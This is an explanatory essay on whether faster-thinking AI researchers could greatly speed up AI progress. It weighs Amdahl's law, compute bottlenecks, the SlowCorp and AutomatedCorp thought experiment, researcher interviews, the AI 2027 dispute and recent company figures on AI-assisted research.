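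Jones's formula measures progress per dollar and leaves out how long each experiment takes. The laboratory in the table may make progress 3.1 times as fast by running more and better-chosen experiments at once, but a three-week experiment still takes three weeks to give a result. Ten such experiments in a row take 30 weeks, so to finish sooner, a fast thinker has to find a way to complete the project with fewer of them.

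## AI research as the test case

Forecasts of very fast progress depend more on AI research than on any other field, because its results improve the AI systems that do the research. A better training method can produce a system that is smarter, faster or cheaper to run, and that system can look for further improvements. A new drug, by contrast, does not help an AI system look for the next one.

Fast thinking should also help more in AI research than in a biology laboratory, because an AI experiment is a computation. A researcher changes the data or the training method, trains a model and measures the result. With a small model, this may take only hours. But experiments need chips, which are expensive and scarce, and training a leading model takes weeks or months. If each training run takes three months, a company that does them one after another can finish only four a year, however fast its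 researchers think.

A company can use a better algorithm almost at once, but it has to wait for a factory to make a better chip. So most of the debate is about how much more a company could learn from its existing chips if its researchers thought much faster.

### Three companies with the same computing power

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland imagine three companies that each have the same total computation to use, about what ten million Nvidia H100 chips can do in a year. The companies differ in how much time and how many people they have.

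| Company | Time | Researchers and engineers | Their quality | H100s per person during that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Nobody above the median | 625,000 |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | As at a leading AI company | 2,500 |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All world-class | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers do 50 subjective years of work in one calendar year. SlowCorp is the reverse case, where people think 50 times more slowly than we do and get through about a week of ordinary thinking while their chips run for a year.

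Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match all of SlowCorp's progress. If so, having slower, fewer and weaker staff cuts the progress from the same amount of computation at least tenfold. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times.

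SlowCorp has 800 workers, NormalCorp has 4,000, and AutomatedCorp has 200,000. Greenblatt and Lifland chose these numbers because extra workers add less as a company grows. They assume a parallel exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 workers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so the fivefold and fiftyfold increases are each worth a factor of about three.

Their factor of 50 is also larger than the speed-up factor s because it includes a factor of three for working around the clock and an allowance for better coordination and for passing easy tasks to weaker, quicker models. AI systems that thought about 17 times as fast as people would therefore be fast enough. Each of these researchers would use about ten H100s, so all 200,000 of them would use a fifth of the company's chips and leave the rest for experiments.

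A 20-fold gain is a lot to expect if researchers wait for computation as they do now. Even if AutomatedCorp's larger workforce counted as a further threefold speed-up, making its labour 150 times as fast, Amdahl's law would allow a 20-fold gain only if thinking took up about 96% of NormalCorp's time. The estimate therefore depends on faster researchers learning much more from each hour of computation.

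### Objections to the comparison

One critic argued that SlowCorp would do badly because AI companies have developed their methods for today's ratio of people to chips, and nobody knows what to do with 625,000 chips per researcher. SlowCorp could not finish a normal pretraining run, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, because that takes longer than a week. The critic concluded that we could learn little about AutomatedCorp from SlowCorp's poor results.

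An industry that had always had such slow staff would have developed different methods. Its training runs would use far more chips at once and finish in a day, and it would have automated much of the routine search for good settings. The critic still expects this industry to progress more slowly than the real one, but finds it very hard to guess by how much. Part of the tenfold loss may therefore come from the sudden change. AutomatedCorp would also face a sudden change, from 2,500 chips per researcher to one, though its researchers would have many subjective years to adapt.

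Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore both SlowCorp's trouble with long training runs and any benefit AutomatedCorp might get from runs that last several of its fifty years. This makes the comparison fairer, but a real company with fast AI researchers would still have to wait for its training runs.

They also consider an objection from economics. A company usually balances its spending on staff and chips, and moving away from that balance may hurt more in one direction than it helps in the other. For example, a farmer would lose most of the wheat with a hundredth of the usual water but gain little with a hundred times as much. They reply that the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, so the field doesn't seem to work only within a narrow range of ratios of computing power to staff. The critic answers that this growth was gradual, which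 gave researchers time to adapt.

In their most general reply, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have the same computers. The aliens might doubt that researchers who think at human speed would help much, and they would be wrong. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that people should expect a similar gain from the next increase in speed, unless someone can show that the benefits run out at about the human level.

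Amdahl's law gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for computation. Thinking 50 times more slowly would make a project take 25.5 times as long, but thinking 50 times faster would make it go only 1.96 times as fast. The aliens could discover they were in the better position by timing their own work, because thinking would take 98% of their time.

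This calculation assumes that researchers run the same experiments whatever their speed, which is unlikely. Researchers whose thinking is slow and expensive will leave the chips running on a badly chosen experiment, while faster researchers have time to plan it more carefully. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that a detailed understanding of AI research could break the symmetry, but they doubt that anyone can gain one without running experiments that vary the amount of labour.

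Another critic thought a 10-fold speedup more likely than a 20-fold one, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. The reply was that even with a pessimistic parallel exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would make research about five times as fast, and AutomatedCorp's workers are also 50 times as fast. The thought experiment also assumes that the AI researchers are varied enough not to share all their blind spots.

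Even if the best guess is right, it applies only to algorithms. Greenblatt and Lifland expect such a company to make at least three years' worth of overall AI progress in a year, which is a much weaker claim than twenty years. Overall progress also depends on the supply of chips, and improvements may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

### What AI researchers expect

In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies answered a similar question for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each as skilled as the original and 30 times as fast, which would give it 900 times as much labour. The copies would run on their own chips, and computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate.

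The table converts the researchers' answers into multiples of the normal pace.

| Researcher | A past project of their own | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times over the next 3 years' worth of progress, 2–2.5 over 10, 3 over 30 |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 3.3 times over 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8–11 times, possibly far more | 20 times over 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times over 3 years' worth, 2.5–3.3 over 10 |
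| 5 | No estimate | 3 times over 3 years' worth, 5–10 over 10 |

Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times, though Researcher 1's answer for three years is below that range. Researchers 1 and 5 expected larger gains over longer periods, perhaps because there is more time to find ways around the obstacles. Researcher 4 expected the gain to shrink as the period lengthened.

All these gains are small for a 900-fold increase in labour, and most of the researchers blamed the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments already queue for chips, so extra thinkers would mainly lengthen the queue. But small experiments often wait for someone to write the code, and fast AI researchers could run many more of them. How useful those would be depends on whether the results carry over to large models. For example, one researcher said that training a model on human feedback works with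 GPT-3 but may do nothing for its much smaller predecessors.

The researchers disagreed most about how much computation their companies waste. Estimates of how much eliminating bugs would speed up experiments ranged from 5% to fivefold, partly because the researchers defined bugs differently. One included experiments that run perfectly but answer a misguided question, and thought avoiding these would save a great deal. Estimates of the speed-up from running experiments at the smallest useful scale ranged from 5% to tenfold. Researcher 3 thought better priorities alone could make a project 10 to 100 times as fast, while Researcher 4 thought they hardly mattered.

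Faster thinkers could speed up AI research by choosing better experiments. If most experiments now teach researchers almost nothing, a company could make much faster progress on the same chips by leaving those out. But there is little to improve if companies already choose well, and then the wait for computation sets the pace. One researcher said that near-optimal experimental design would not be much better than what competent people already do. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, so better selection could help a lot.

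Five people are too few to establish a typical view. The interviewers found them through their own contacts, and Forethought thinks they expect faster progress than most. They also answered before AI agents could do much research. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. People at the companies know more about how such research works, but they may also have chosen their jobs because they expected fast progress.

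### The dispute over AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, relies on much larger gains. Its forecast estimates how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI or more chips. It then divides that time by the speed-up from AI, which grows at each milestone. The last column of the table shows how long each stage would take if the speed-up stayed at its starting value.

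| Stage | Time for people alone | Speed-up at start and end | Time at the starting speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 to 25 times | 8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 5 months |

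*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objected that almost any slow step would rule out speed-ups this large. Besides running experiments, developers have to collect data, design tests, manage training runs and check that models are safe. In an example from the discussion below the essay, AI greatly speeds up 190 of 200 activities but does not help with the other ten. If those ten make up 1% of the work, progress can be at most 100 times as fast. For a 2,000-fold gain, the steps that do not speed up would have to take less than 0.05% of the original time, or under four and a half hours out of a year.

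AI 2027 had anticipated this objection. It imagines an AI system that is very good at choosing experiments but cannot help run them. Even if running experiments took half the researchers' time, better choices could more than double the rate of progress. The essay's author accepted that good choices can make up for some slow steps but doubted they could make up for all.

Greenblatt replied that AI 2027 defines each milestone by the system's weakest relevant skill. Its superhuman AI researcher has to be better than people at anything that would otherwise hold research back, so no neglected activities would remain by that stage. Another reply was that a system only as good as a person at the ten activities, but 30 times as fast, would finish them in a thirtieth of the time. That would raise the limit in the example from 100 times to 3,000 times.

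*Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* accepts this point and withdraws the objection in its original form. It still raises doubts about how long it would take to build a system with no such weak skill, and whether that system could make do with limited chips, data and human experts. The first doubt matters a great deal for when the speed-up would happen, because people would have to do more of the work of building such a system themselves.

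When a company's AI researchers can do everything, computation is the part that doesn't speed up, so Amdahl's law still applies. One commenter compared AI research with pure mathematics. A huge number of copies of the best mathematicians, all running 1,000 times as fast as people, would surely make mathematics advance more than 1,000 times faster. Anyone who expects a smaller speedup in AI research has to explain why needing chips would reduce it.

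The same commenter guessed that better judgement and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of computation over 100 times as useful. The commenter extrapolated this figure from differences between people. If the best employee at an AI company gets ten times as much out of the chips as the median one, a system ahead of the best employee by two gaps of that size would get 100 times as much as that employee. The tenfold difference is also a guess, and there is no evidence yet on whether the pattern continues beyond the best people.

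### Whether researchers can replace chips

AI companies' past spending offers some evidence of how far thought can replace computation. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected estimates of staff, wages, computing power and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used these to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation, from how readily the companies switched to whichever got cheaper.

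Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means that researchers and chips can easily replace each other. But models also grew, so experiments on models nearly as large as the leading ones became more expensive relative to wages, and the companies still spent a growing share of their money on computation. If researchers need experiments of that size, the same data give an elasticity of about zero.

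The two estimates have very different implications for a fast thinker. Suppose a company spends half its research budget on labour and half on computation, and its labour then becomes 50 times as productive while its chips stay the same. The table shows the results from a model like Whitfill and Wu's.

| σ | Increase in research effort | Increase with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
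| 0.5 | 1.96 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 7.1 times | Unlimited |
| 2.58 | 19 times | Unlimited |

The highest estimate gives about the same gain as Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess, and the lowest gives no gain. Whitfill and Wu do not know which version of the model is right. They have only 27 observations, and they had to assume that each company always used a third as much computation for research as for training its main models. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs. A wrong ratio could affect their results only if the true ratio changed over the years.

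Both researchers later contributed to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which describes their findings as inconclusive. It suggests that AI companies could settle the question by randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and computation. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

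Cunningham and colleagues also discuss evidence that small experiments may be a poor substitute for large ones. Research by Gundlach and others suggests that better algorithms cut the computation needed to pretrain a model by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale but 2.5 a year at the scale of leading models. Some improvements therefore help only in large models. A company with fast researchers and a fixed number of chips might discover such improvements but not be able to benefit fully from them.

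AI may also speed up only some parts of training a model. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI researchers nearly eliminate the computation needed for one, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI improves one part, then slows as the other part comes to use most of the computation. They think the largest gains may come where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, with smaller gains in designing new architectures.

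### How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Most evidence on what AI already does for AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company also found that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress.

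These two findings are consistent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes an Anthropic study that sorts the company's model research into 378 task categories, weights them by staff time and rates how far AI has automated each one. If the 26% is a share of staff time, and Claude did all of that work instantly while everything else stayed the same, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps people with the other 74%, so the real gain could be larger, but doubling the pace would require saving half the total time.

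OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. An agent that has to stop for a person partway through a task gains much less from fast thinking, as seen in the logs of coding agents.

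Other figures suggest larger gains but are harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Studies of coding output give good reason not to equate that with eight times as much progress. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Technical workers whom METR surveyed put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. People can misjudge how much a tool helps them, and a METR study of experienced programmers found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed them down.

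Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to test whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more people or chips. Even if fast AI researchers sped up progress, it might not keep accelerating. Research could become ten times as fast and then stay at that pace or slow down if each improvement did too little to help find the next.

The test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms is estimated to raise a model's score by about 4.5 points. Efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so another doubling of efficiency requires roughly another doubling of effort. The process can therefore sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain is enough to double research effort, or about 15% more effort per point.

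Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. If AI gave researchers no benefit then and makes them four times as productive now, each point has added about 9% to their productivity. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research effort increases less than productivity at the tasks people do, because research also needs chips. With a twofold gain, each point would have added only about 4%.

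They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but their estimate is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company must expect a benefit, but the figure measures the computing power devoted to AI labour, not what that labour achieves.

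Tadepalli asks whether recent trends, if they continued, would eventually produce a self-sustaining acceleration, and reaches a less definite result. In this model, AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task, because otherwise the remaining human work limits the pace. Each chip also has to do more work on the tasks AI can already do, or a fixed number of chips will have to cover more and more tasks.

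AI's range of tasks seems to be growing quickly enough. Efficiency is much closer to the threshold, since each doubling of total research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient and the model requires more than 2. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, 49% of the simulations produced a self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli warns that this is not a probability, partly because the data are so uncertain. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by up to a factor of ten.

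The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Its 49% figure therefore depends on AI researchers always having enough chips to test their ideas. Most of Forethought's interviewees expected a shortage of chips to limit those researchers.
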